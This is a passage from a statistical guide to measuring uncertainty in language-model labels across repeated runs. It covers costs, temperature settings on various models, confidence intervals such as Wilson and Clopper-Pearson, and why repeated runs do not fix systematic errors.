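Cecere and colleagues chose five runs because earlier research on ranking answers by uncertainty had found that five gave results close to those from ten. A narrow interval for a single item requires more runs. If 7 of 10 runs give the same label, the Wilson interval is 0.40 to 0.89. If 28 of 40 do, it is 0.55 to 0.82, which is a little over half as wide. More runs measure the model's behavior more precisely but don't correct its errors.

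The cost rises in proportion to the number of runs. Suppose there are 10,000 items and each call uses 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much. One call to Opus 5.5 then costs 0.4 cents for input and 0.4 cents for output.

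| Runs per item | Calls | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Chance of seeing a label with probability 0.1 at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $80 | $160 | 10% |
| 10 | 100,000 | $800 | $1,600 | 65% |
| 40 | 400,000 | $3,200 | $6,400 | 99% |

The output figure is the one to check in a pilot, because Anthropic bills reasoning tokens as output, according to its *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. A one-word label can therefore cost as much as a paragraph. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 200, the ten-run bill for Opus 5.5 would be $2,400. Repeated runs can save money on input because they send the same prompt each time, and cached prompt tokens cost $0.20 per million for both models. If nine of every ten runs read the prompt from the cache, the $800 bill would fall to about $460, plus any charge for storing the prompt.

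### Giving more runs to the items that need them

Most items in an ordinary dataset are easy, and most of the 40 runs on an easy item are wasted. A two-stage scheme gives every item five runs, then gives 35 more to any item whose first five runs don't all give the same label.

Suppose the model's most likely label has a probability of 0.99 on 8,000 easy items and 0.7 on 2,000 hard ones, with one alternative label in each case. About 390 of the easy items and 1,660 of the hard ones will get differing labels in the first five runs. The second stage adds about 72,000 calls to the first 50,000, so the total is 122,000 instead of 400,000, and Opus 5.5 costs about $970 instead of $3,200. But about 340 of the hard items get five identical labels and stop there, so they can't be distinguished from the easy items that do the same.

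This kind of stopping distorts the label shares. An item with a true probability of 0.7 stops early mainly when its first five runs happen to give the same label, which makes its share 1.0. Averaged over many repetitions of the whole scheme, its share is 0.743 instead of 0.7. Intervals also become less reliable, because the standard formulas assume a number of runs fixed in advance. An item with exactly even odds stops early 6% of the time, and its Wilson interval for five out of five then runs from 0.57 to 1, which excludes the true value of 0.5. Even if the second stage works as intended, overall coverage for such items falls to about 90%.

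For items that go to the second stage, it is better to compute the interval from the 35 new runs alone, because the first five were used to select the item. Excluding them removes the dependence between the selection and the estimate and loses little precision.

Items that stop early need a separate check, because no formula can show which of them had early runs that agreed only by chance. One can give a random sample of 200 the extra 35 runs as well, which costs another $56 at the Opus 5.5 rate. In this example, about nine of the 200 would be hard items, and that share gives an estimate of how many hard items are among the rest. The report should give the number of runs behind each share, since "40 of 40" is stronger evidence than "5 of 5".

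The first stage also has to use the same temperature, or the same balanced set of temperatures, as the second. At T = 0.1, almost every item, hard or easy, would get five identical labels, and its sampling would stop after the first stage.

### Answers that are not labels

An invalid answer can be a misworded label, a refusal, or an output that ends too soon, and each needs different treatment. A mapping written in advance can handle misworded labels, for instance by counting "complaints" as "complaint". Someone who writes the mapping after seeing the results can easily accept near misses for the expected label and reject them for the others.

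Truncated output is a fault in the set-up. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* warns that reasoning counts toward the output token limit, so a call with a low limit can stop after the reasoning and before any answer. The runs lost this way have the longest reasoning, so they are unlikely to be a random sample. Raising the limit and repeating all the runs on the affected items, including those that succeeded, fixes this. The same guide says that safety classifiers can also decline a request. If the text itself triggers them, more runs will probably produce more refusals, so a person should label that item.

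The report should count any invalid answers that remain. If ten runs return "complaint" six times, "question" once and nothing usable three times, the share for "complaint" is 0.86 of the valid runs. Had all ten been valid, it could have been anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. The missing answers matter only if the conclusion changes between the two ends of that range, in which case the item needs either a better prompt or human review. Retrying each failed call until it yields a label gives the same expected shares as dropping the failures, and it hides how many there were.

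Restricting the output to a list of labels can often prevent invalid answers. For classification, Anthropic suggests using tools with enumerated fields, which accept only the permitted labels. The restriction can change the result, because a model that would have answered "neither" now has to choose a label, so the list should include one for unclear cases. On Claude Haiku 5.5, forcing the model to use such a tool also makes it skip its reasoning, so forced and unforced runs have different label distributions and should not be pooled.

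### What to record

To repeat the work, someone needs the full prompt, the labels in the order given to the model, the temperature, top-p, top-k, any seed, and the limit on output tokens. The log for each run should include the raw output, the label extracted from it, the reason the output ended, and the time of the call. If the raw outputs are saved, a later reader can apply a different rule for invalid answers without repeating the runs.

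The model's exact version matters because a general name can point to different versions over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists dated snapshots, such as the one from August 7, 2025, that let users lock in one version. Providers eventually retire locked versions too. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement from its API on November 30, 2026, which is 14 months after the date in the model's identifier.

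The log should also record default settings. Reasoning models have an "effort" setting that controls how much they reason, and its default is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 but high on Claude Fable 5.2, so requests to these two models that leave it out are not comparable. If a sample with gold labels will later be used to convert shares into probabilities of being correct, its runs should follow the same scheme as the main dataset. Bhattacharjya and colleagues similarly expect their own trained confidence scores to work better when the sampling procedure stays the same.

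The log should also record which service handled each call, because some services discard settings without warning. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, does this for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5. A quick test is to run a few borderline items 20 times at each end of the temperature range. If the runs agree equally often at both ends, the setting may not have reached the model.

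### Which closed models still accept a temperature

As of early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted the temperature setting on their recent models, but in different ways. The main sources are Anthropic's migration guides and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also warns that the hidden watermark in older models' text may be unreliable at a non-default temperature, which implies that those models still accept one.

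| Model | Temperature setting |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic tells users to omit it; some values return an error |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same restriction as Fable 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Probably the same: Anthropic lists no difference from Fable 5.2 here |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Returns an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Any non-default value returns an error, according to Anthropic |
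| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic tells users to omit it; it can return an error |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 and 3, Sonnet 4.6 | Accepted |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accepted, but Anthropic doesn't allow temperature and top-p together |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI tells users to remove it |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Accepted only with reasoning effort set to "none" |

GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the models in that guide, so the safest way to check which temperatures it accepts is a trial call. OpenAI warns in its API reference that support for settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Some GPT-5 models also had such restrictions. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reports that GPT-5 nano rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1.

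On OpenAI's current models, users can vary the temperature only when the model doesn't reason first. Token probabilities are available only under the same condition, so for one-token labels, users can run a temperature sweep only where a single call returning those probabilities could replace it. With GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons, repeated sampling is still useful but must use the default temperature.

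### What to vary when the temperature is fixed

*Repeated runs at the default setting* are the simplest substitute. The tokens the model samples, including those in its reasoning, vary between runs, and the share of runs that return each label estimates the label distribution that ordinary users face. But nobody outside the company can increase the variation if, for every item, all ten runs return the same label.

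Claude's watermark might also make such runs less independent than they look. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the few preceding words replace the random number usually used to choose the next word. If nothing else were random, two runs with the same prompt would tend to make the same choices. This is only a possibility, because Anthropic doesn't discuss repeated runs and the watermark has little effect where one word is clearly best. Still, it is a reason to be a little wary of perfect agreement among a watermarked model's runs.

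Changing the effort setting is a poor substitute for changing the temperature. It affects how long the model reasons and probably how often it is right, so pooling low-effort and high-effort runs mixes labels from a weaker labeler and a stronger one.

A user who runs *an open-weight model* on their own machine can set the temperature, read the token scores and keep the same version indefinitely. But the spread of labels then describes the open-weight model rather than the model it replaces. If a company labels its messages with Claude Opus 5.5 and measures uncertainty with a small Llama model, it learns which messages are hard for Llama. Some of them will be hard for Claude too, but a label's share of Llama's answers does not directly measure Claude's label distribution. An open-weight model works best for this purpose when it also supplies the labels.

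*Reworded prompts* vary the instructions. Someone might write five versions of the request to classify a message, or list the labels in five different orders, and run each version several times. This can reveal a sensitivity to wording that repeated runs of a single prompt miss, since a model may consistently return one label for one wording and another label for a different wording.

Suppose five wordings get four runs each, and "complaint" is the answer in 12 of the 20. If the counts per wording are 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, the model is unsure whatever the wording. If they are 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, the model is consistent within each wording, and the choice of wording decides the label. The overall share is 0.6 in both cases, but in the second the 20 runs provide little more information than five observations, so an interval that treats them as 20 independent draws will be much too narrow. To distinguish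 these cases, the analysis should keep the counts for each wording separate and use at least two runs per wording.

The wordings must also describe the same task. "Is the customer complaining?" and "Does the customer want something fixed?" have different correct answers for some messages, so disagreement between the model's answers may reflect a change in the task. It is safer to keep the label definitions identical and reword only the text around them. It is also safer to choose the wordings before seeing any results. Every item should get the same set of wordings, because otherwise one item may seem more uncertain than another only because its prompt was more confusing.

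## Computing an interval for one item

Suppose that someone has run one item 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and that all 20 answers are valid:

| Label | T = 0.1 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All runs | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 0.70 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

A has a clear lead, but the model might not give A more than half the time over many more runs at the same four temperatures. A confidence interval can help to assess whether it would.

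### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval needs only the number of runs, n, and the number that returned the label, x. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96:

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) · √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

For label A, x is 14 and n is 20. The first part is (14 + 1.92)/(20 + 3.84) = 0.668. The part after the ± sign is 1.96/23.84 × √(4.2 + 0.96) = 0.187. The interval runs from 0.481 to 0.855. It includes 0.5, so the 20 runs don't establish that A has a majority. If the share stayed at 0.7, about 25 runs would be enough to exclude 0.5. With 21 out of 30, the interval would run from 0.52 to 0.83.

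It is easier to show that A is more likely than B, because A can lead without having a majority. Of the 19 runs that returned A or B, 14 returned A. The Wilson interval for 14 out of 19 is 0.51 to 0.88, which just excludes an even split. The more cautious Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.49 to 0.91, which includes it. Because two reasonable methods disagree, the evidence that A is more likely is borderline.

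The formula gives the range of probabilities that are compatible with the observed share of 0.70. If the true probability is p, the share from 20 runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/20), and the interval contains every p that differs from 0.70 by at most 1.96 of these standard errors. The standard error is 0.112 at the lower end, p = 0.481, and 0.079 at the upper end, p = 0.855, so the interval extends further below 0.70 than above it.

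### Why the textbook interval fails near 0 and 1

Most introductory textbooks teach the normal, or Wald, interval, which extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on either side of the observed share. For A this gives 0.70 ± 1.96 × 0.102, or 0.499 to 0.901, which is similar to the Wilson interval. The Wald interval works poorly when the share is close to 0 or 1. For 19 out of 20 it runs from 0.85 to 1.05, although a probability cannot exceed 1. For 20 out of 20 the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 1.

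These failures reduce coverage. Suppose the model returns a label with probability 0.95. All 20 runs will return it 36% of the time, and the textbook interval will then miss 0.95. Its coverage is therefore 64%, well below the intended 95%, while the Wilson interval's is 92%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that more runs don't always help. With a true probability of 0.5, the textbook interval's coverage is 95.1% for 17 runs but 91.9% for 40. Coverage rises and falls as runs are added because the count can only be a whole number.

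For 40 or fewer runs, they recommended the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method that gives similar results. Two recent papers on language models reach much the same conclusion. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook interval covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that initially treats all probabilities as equally likely did well at every size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) tested sample sizes from 10 to 250 and found that the textbook interval's coverage sometimes fell to 60% or less. Both papers study accuracy over many texts, but the same mathematics applies when each result is recorded as "label A or not" instead of "correct or not".

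These simulations slightly favor the recommended methods. In the relevant test, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true probabilities evenly from 0 to 1. The Bayesian interval assumes exactly that distribution, so its coverage is guaranteed to be right on average. Drawing the probabilities evenly also hides the drop in the Wilson interval's coverage when the probability is very close to 0 or 1. For example, if the model returns a label with probability 0.983, a Wilson interval from ten runs contains 0.983 only when all ten return that label, which happens 84% of the time. Probabilities this extreme are common in ordinary labeling tasks.

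The coverage of the Clopper-Pearson interval never dips below 95%, but the interval is wider, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". For 14 out of 20, its lower limit is the probability of A at which 14 or more runs would return A only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the probability at which 14 or fewer would.

| Method | 14 of 20 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
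| Textbook (normal) | 0.499 to 0.901 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.481 to 0.855 | 0.722 to 1 |
| Jeffreys | 0.483 to 0.864 | 0.783 to 1 |
| Bayesian, all probabilities equally likely | 0.478 to 0.854 | 0.715 to 0.998 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.457 to 0.881 | 0.692 to 1 |

In Python, `binomtest(14, 20).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` from SciPy returns the Wilson interval, and `method="exact"` returns Clopper-Pearson. It is safest to pass the method by name, because `proportion_ci` takes the confidence level as its first argument and the method as its second. The code in Bowyer and colleagues' paper passes them in the opposite order.

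### When every run gives the same label

A model that gives the same answer in ten runs may still give a different one in a later run. When all n runs agree, the lower limit of the 95% Wilson interval is n/(n + z²), which is 10/13.84 = 0.72 for ten runs. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit is the value of p, the model's probability of giving that answer, at which ten identical answers would occur 2.5% of the time. Solving p¹⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 0.69.

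| Identical runs | Wilson lower limit | Clopper-Pearson lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The unmodified Jeffreys interval is less conservative, with a lower limit of 0.78 for ten unanimous runs. Brown and colleagues noticed that its coverage drops sharply for probabilities near 0 and 1 and suggested a modified version to fix this. For unanimous runs, the modified version has the same lower limit as the Clopper-Pearson interval.

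If the ten runs used different temperatures, the Clopper-Pearson limit still applies, but to the average probability of the label over those runs. For a given average, ten identical answers are most likely when every run has the same probability. If that probability is 0.7, all ten runs return the label 2.8% of the time. If five runs have a probability of 1 and five have 0.4, the average is still 0.7, but the chance of ten identical answers falls to 1%. Unanimity is therefore at least as strong evidence of a high average as it would be at a single temperature. It is weaker evidence about the probability at the highest temperature in the grid, which might account for only two or three of the runs.

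These limits also don't use any information from the rest of the dataset. In the earlier example of 8,000 easy items and 2,000 hard ones, 99% of the items whose ten runs all returned the top label would be easy ones, for which that label has a probability of 0.99. The lower limit of 0.69 still correctly describes what ten runs can show on their own, but it would be a poor guess at the top label's probability for a typical unanimous item.

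### What the pooled share estimates

The 0.70 for label A estimates its probability across the four pooled temperatures. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) point out in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that changing the temperature in effect gives a different language model. On this view, the 0.70 estimates the label's probability under an equal mixture of four models.

A's share depends heavily on the choice of temperature grid. Without the runs at T = 0.1, it would be 9 out of 15, or 0.60. Without the runs at T = 1.0, it would be 12 out of 15, or 0.80. For someone who plans to use the model at T = 1.0, only the five runs made there are directly relevant. A's share in those runs is 2 out of 5, with a Wilson interval from 0.12 to 0.77, so the estimate is very imprecise. The other 15 runs can improve it only if one assumes something about how the probability changes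 with temperature.

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pooled runs in this way. They had four models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, with ten runs at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), and compared the pooled shares with the labels that people had chosen. They reported the difference for each temperature as well as for the pooled runs, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). For a small Qwen model, the difference fell from 0.547 at T = 0 to 0.454 at T = 1.0, while for GPT-5.4-mini it fell only from 0.575 to 0.554. The choice of temperatures would therefore affect some models' pooled results much more than others'.

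The usual formulas assume that every run has the same probability of returning A, which may not be true of runs pooled across temperatures. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, proved that when the probabilities differ, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval still contains the *average* probability at least as often as its confidence level requires, provided that level is 50% or more. The interval from 0.457 to 0.881 for the 20 runs is therefore valid for the average probability over the four temperatures.

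The proof doesn't extend to one-sided limits, such as "the probability is at least 0.49". Mattner and Tasto show that a nominal 95% limit can have coverage slightly below 94.9%. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) extends the correction to every confidence level. At 95%, the correction is tiny and changes the lower limit only for a label that appeared exactly once. For C, it reduces the limit from 0.00256 to 0.00250.

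### Using the temperature groups to get a smaller standard error

The formula √(0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.102 ignores the fact that exactly five runs took place at each temperature. A formula that uses this fact gives a smaller standard error. The pooled share is the average of the four shares, so its variance is the sum of their variances divided by 4². Each share comes from five runs and has a variance of p(1 − p)/5, where p is A's probability at that temperature. Using the observed shares of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for the four values of p gives:

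(0 + 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24) / (16 × 5) = 0.008

The square root is 0.089, which is smaller than the simple formula's 0.102 because A's share changes with temperature. The simple formula uses 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 as the variance of a single run. Of this, 0.16 is the average variance within a temperature, and the other 0.05 is the variance of the four shares around their mean. The 0.05 doesn't contribute to variation between repetitions of the procedure, because each repetition has five runs at each temperature. The simple formula would be right if the software drew a temperature at random for each run, since the number of runs at each temperature would then vary.

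In theory, the grouped formula never gives a larger variance than the simple one, but five runs are too few to estimate each group's variance well. At T = 0.1 all five runs returned A, so the formula sets that group's variance to zero, as though the model could never return anything else at that temperature. The textbook interval has the same flaw when runs are unanimous. Five runs can also be unanimous at higher temperatures. If A's true probability is 0.6, they will all return A or all return something else 9% of the time, and the group will then add nothing to the standard error.

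Even when no group is unanimous, p(1 − p) calculated from a small sample is too small on average, by a fifth with five runs. Dividing by 4 instead of 5 in each group corrects this and raises the standard error from 0.089 to 0.100, which removes most of the apparent gain.

If the true probabilities of A are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, an exact calculation shows that an interval of ±1.96 grouped standard errors contains the true average only 88% of the time, or 93% with the correction. The Wilson interval based on the pooled count contains it 99% of the time. The Wilson interval is wider than necessary, but with so few runs, too wide is better than too narrow. With one run at each temperature, as in the tests by Cecere and colleagues, only the Wilson interval can be used, because the grouped standard error needs a variance estimate at each temperature and a single run can't provide one.

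The grouped formula becomes worthwhile with perhaps 30 or more runs at each temperature, if none of the groups is close to unanimous.

### Resampling within each temperature

The *bootstrap* estimates how much a result would vary by drawing new samples from the data. For the 20 runs it works like this:

1. From the five runs at T = 0.1, draw five at random with replacement, so that the same run can come up more than once.
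2. Do the same at each of the other three temperatures.
3. Calculate A's share among the 20 labels drawn.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the shares, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

Here the interval is 0.50 to 0.85. The lower limit can easily change from one run to the next, because the exact chance of a resampled share of 0.50 or less is 2.56%, just above the 2.5% cutoff. With 10,000 repeats, about one analyst in three would get 0.55 instead and might conclude that A has a majority. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) recommends 10,000 repeats for routine use and more when the result is borderline.

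More repeats don't make up for having only a few runs. The bootstrap has the same bias as the uncorrected grouped formula, and its standard error is also 0.089. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* explains that the bias depends on the size of each group, not the total sample size. Its example is a British survey on welfare fraud with two people in each group, where the bootstrap standard error would be about 29% too small. Five runs at each of 20 temperatures would therefore have the same proportional bias as five runs at each of four temperatures.

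The bootstrap fails for unanimous items. If every run returned A, every resample contains only A's, and the interval is 1 to 1. The same problem occurs within a temperature group whose runs all agree. In the example, the five runs at T = 0.1 contribute five A's to every resample, as if A were certain at that temperature.

Anglin suggests adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data before resampling. For ten identical answers, this gives an interval from 0.75 to 1, which is close to the Wilson result. But Anglin didn't test it on runs grouped by temperature. Adding two imaginary runs to each of the four groups would add eight imaginary runs to the 20 real ones and lower A's share from 0.70 to 0.64. For a plain label share, the Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval is simpler and more reliable. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, but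 only when there are many runs at each temperature.

### Intervals for several labels at once

A 95% interval for A has a 5% chance of missing the true probability, and so do the intervals for B and C. The chance that at least one of the three misses is therefore higher than 5%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of labels. With three labels, each interval has an error rate of 1.67%, and z in the Wilson formula rises from 1.96 to 2.39. Leo Goodman proposed the resulting intervals in 1965, and some software lists them under his name.

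| Label | Share | Wilson, one label | Goodman, all three labels | Bayesian, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 0.43 to 0.88 | 0.45 to 0.83 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.09 to 0.52 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.23 |

With two labels, the correction is unnecessary because the interval for one determines the interval for the other. With more than two, the correction should count every permitted label, including those that never appeared.

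The corrected interval is also sensible when reporting only the most frequent label, because choosing the label after seeing the results favors labels that appeared often by chance. If two labels are equally likely, the more frequent one still has an average share of 0.62 in ten runs.

The Bayesian intervals in the table come from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to one. Computing them requires a *prior*, an assumption about which probabilities were plausible before the runs. A uniform prior treats every set of probabilities as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary run for each permitted label. The counts of 14, 5 and 1 therefore become 15, 6 and 2, and the estimates become 15/23 = 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09. Unlike a confidence interval, this interval has a 95% probability of containing the model's probability,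 as long as the prior is reasonable.

The prior matters more when there are many permitted labels. Inoshita and colleagues' task had 28, so a uniform prior would add 28 imaginary runs to the 20 real ones and lower the estimate for A from 0.70 to 15/48 = 0.31. Spreading a single imaginary run evenly over all 28 labels would give 0.67. Anyone reporting results from this method therefore has to state both the prior and the number of labels.

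A prior can also contain information from earlier data. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses the Dirichlet distribution to rank models from repeated runs, and suggests that results from an older version of a model could supply the prior for a newer one. For labeling, this would help only if the two versions behave similarly on the same item.

### Ordered and numeric labels

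If the labels are grades or ratings, a disagreement between 1 and 5 is more serious than one between 1 and 2. The share of the most frequent label doesn't reflect this. Suppose A, B and C mean mild, moderate and severe, and are scored 1, 2 and 3. The average score of the 20 runs is (14 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 1 × 3)/20 = 1.35. The standard deviation is 0.587, so the standard error is 0.587/√20 = 0.131. Student's t-distribution gives a 95% interval of 1.35 ± 0.27, or 1.08 to 1.62.

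Like the textbook interval for a share, this interval shrinks to a point when every run gives the same score. Hariri and colleagues avoid this problem with exact formulas for the mean and standard deviation of a weighted score under the Dirichlet distribution. With a uniform prior, the 20 runs have a mean of 1.43 and a standard deviation of 0.13. If ten runs on a five-point scale all return 4, the standard deviation is 0.24 instead of zero. But the prior also pulls the mean towards the middle of the scale, to 3.67, so it would be wise to report the plain average as well.

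Scores of 1, 2 and 3 assume that the step from mild to moderate is as large as the step from moderate to severe. Counting how often the model returns a given grade *or worse* avoids this assumption. Six of the 20 runs returned moderate or severe, a share of 0.30 with a Wilson interval from 0.15 to 0.52. One run returned severe, a share of 0.05 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.24. Each share is an ordinary proportion, so the methods for a single label apply without change.

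### Why the range across temperatures is not a confidence interval

A's share falls from 1.0 at the lowest temperature to 0.4 at the highest, but the range from 0.4 to 1.0 is not a confidence interval because it has no known coverage. More runs also don't necessarily narrow it. With 500 runs at each temperature and the same shares, the range would still be 0.4 to 1.0, while the Wilson interval for the average would narrow to 0.68 to 0.72. Adding a higher temperature could widen the range, even though there would be more data.

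With few runs, the range also includes a lot of chance variation. If A's probability were 0.7 at all four temperatures, the highest and lowest shares from five runs at each would still differ by 0.41 on average, and by 0.6 or more 29% of the time. The size of the range is therefore weak evidence that temperature matters for this item. The steady fall from five A's to two is somewhat better evidence, and a standard trend test gives a p-value of about 0.03.

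The shares at each temperature are still worth reporting because they show whether the answer depends on temperature. They belong next to the confidence interval, with the number of runs used to calculate each share.

### What the intervals assume

All the intervals for one item assume that the model, the prompt and the settings stayed the same, apart from the planned changes in temperature. If the provider updates the model during sampling, a label's share of the answers describes a mixture of two versions. If all the T = 0.1 calls run on Monday and all the T = 1.0 calls run on Friday, an update between those days would look like an effect of temperature. Running the calls for all temperatures in one random order prevents this.

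The runs also have to be independent, so each call should start a new conversation, without earlier answers in the prompt. Any cache that stores complete responses should be off, since ten copies of one stored answer amount to a single run.

Whether runs count as independent also depends on what the interval describes. Using the same prompt for all 20 runs is fine if the interval describes only how the model responds to that prompt, but not if it is meant to cover other wordings or items. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which studied models playing strategic games, first calculated Wilson intervals as if all the trials were independent. When it instead resampled whole groups of trials that shared the same conditions, the intervals were about four times as wide for a typical model. Intervals for a model's error rate have a similar problem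 when the model tends to repeat the same mistakes across runs. In one simulation in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), their coverage fell to between 48% and 59%.

Finally, the intervals describe the model's behavior, so even a very narrow one around 0.70 would not show that A is the right label.

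## Why more runs do not remove a model's errors

Suppose the phone message is really a question, but the model labels it "complaint" in all 100 runs. The Wilson interval for the probability that the model gives this label is 0.96 to 1. The interval describes the model's behavior correctly, even though the label is wrong. Another 900 runs with the same result would raise the lower limit to 0.996 without correcting the label.

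*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item, from systematic error, which distorts labels in a consistent direction. Repeated runs average out sampling randomness, which is one source of random error. But if a model labels every message that mentions a bill as a complaint, each new run repeats the mistake. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) includes a proof that, as runs accumulate, the majority label converges on the model's most probable answer. The proof doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it also holds when the most probable one is wrong.

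### Independent runs can be correlated evidence

The interval formulas for one item treat its runs as independent given the item's own label probability, which is reasonable if each call starts afresh. When that probability is unknown, someone using the runs to infer the true label should treat them as strongly correlated, because they all share it.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 messages whose gold label is "question". On 900 of them, each run has a 5% chance of returning "complaint", and on the other 100, a 95% chance. Runs on any one message are independent, because earlier results don't change that message's error rate. But the user doesn't know which group a message belongs to. For a message picked at random, the first run has a 14% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the message is probably one of the 100 that the model usually mislabels, and the chance that the second run is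 also wrong rises to 66%.

With two possible labels, a majority vote over repeated runs favors the label the model is already more likely to give for that item, as *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) explains. In the example, a majority vote over very many runs gets the 900 messages right and the 100 wrong. The error rate falls from 14% to 10%, and more runs do not lower it further.

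Single-run accuracy doesn't determine whether voting will help. Suppose a model averages 75% accuracy in a single run. If it has a 0.75 chance of being right on every item, unlimited voting raises its accuracy to 100%. If it is always right on 60% of the items and has a 0.375 chance of being right on each of the rest, unlimited voting lowers its accuracy to 60%.

### How many independent runs ten runs are worth

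The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how much more alike two runs on the same item are than runs on different items with the same gold label. It equals the variance of the items' error probabilities divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average error probability. In the example with 1,000 messages, ρ is 0.0729/0.1204 = 0.61. It would be 0 if every message had the same error probability, and 1 if the runs on each message always agreed.

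To see what this does to the evidence, score each run 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A single run has a variance of p(1 − p), and two runs on the same item have a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The sum of N runs has N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so the mean of the runs has a variance of:

p(1 − p)/N · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The mean of m independent runs, each on a different item, would have a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of runs*:

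m = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish proposed in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters. Anglin applies it to language-model classifiers. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but can't exceed it.

| ρ | Ten runs are worth | A hundred runs are worth | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
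| 0.2 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) solves the formula for the number of judgments needed to reach a target. At ρ = 0.2, it takes 16 runs to match four independent judgments, and no number of runs matches five. When measuring a model's error rate, it is therefore better to use calls on new items before repeating runs on the same ones. At ρ = 0.8, 1,000 calls on 1,000 different items are equivalent to 1,000 independent judgments, while ten runs on each of 100 items are equivalent to only 122.

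Raising the temperature can lower ρ without making the majority labels any better. Suppose the error probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 apply to one-token labels at T = 1. At T = 2 they become 0.19 and 0.81, and ρ falls from 0.61 to 0.19. By the formula, ten runs are now equivalent to 3.7 independent ones instead of 1.55. But the same 100 messages still have the wrong majority label. The additional runs mostly remove noise that the higher temperature added.

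### Measured correlations

Zhang and Martinez measured this correlation directly in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, a Google paper first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026. They had seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge whether the answer in a response to a question was correct. The models judged 250 human-labeled items. Of these, 150 came from the VerifyBench benchmark, and about half of those responses were correct. The other 100 came from a harder version of the benchmark, and 24% of those were correct.

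Each model judged every item ten times at T = 0.7 under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. One prompt supplied a reference answer, and another did the same but also asked for a difficulty rating. The third gave no reference answer, so the model had to work out the correct answer itself.

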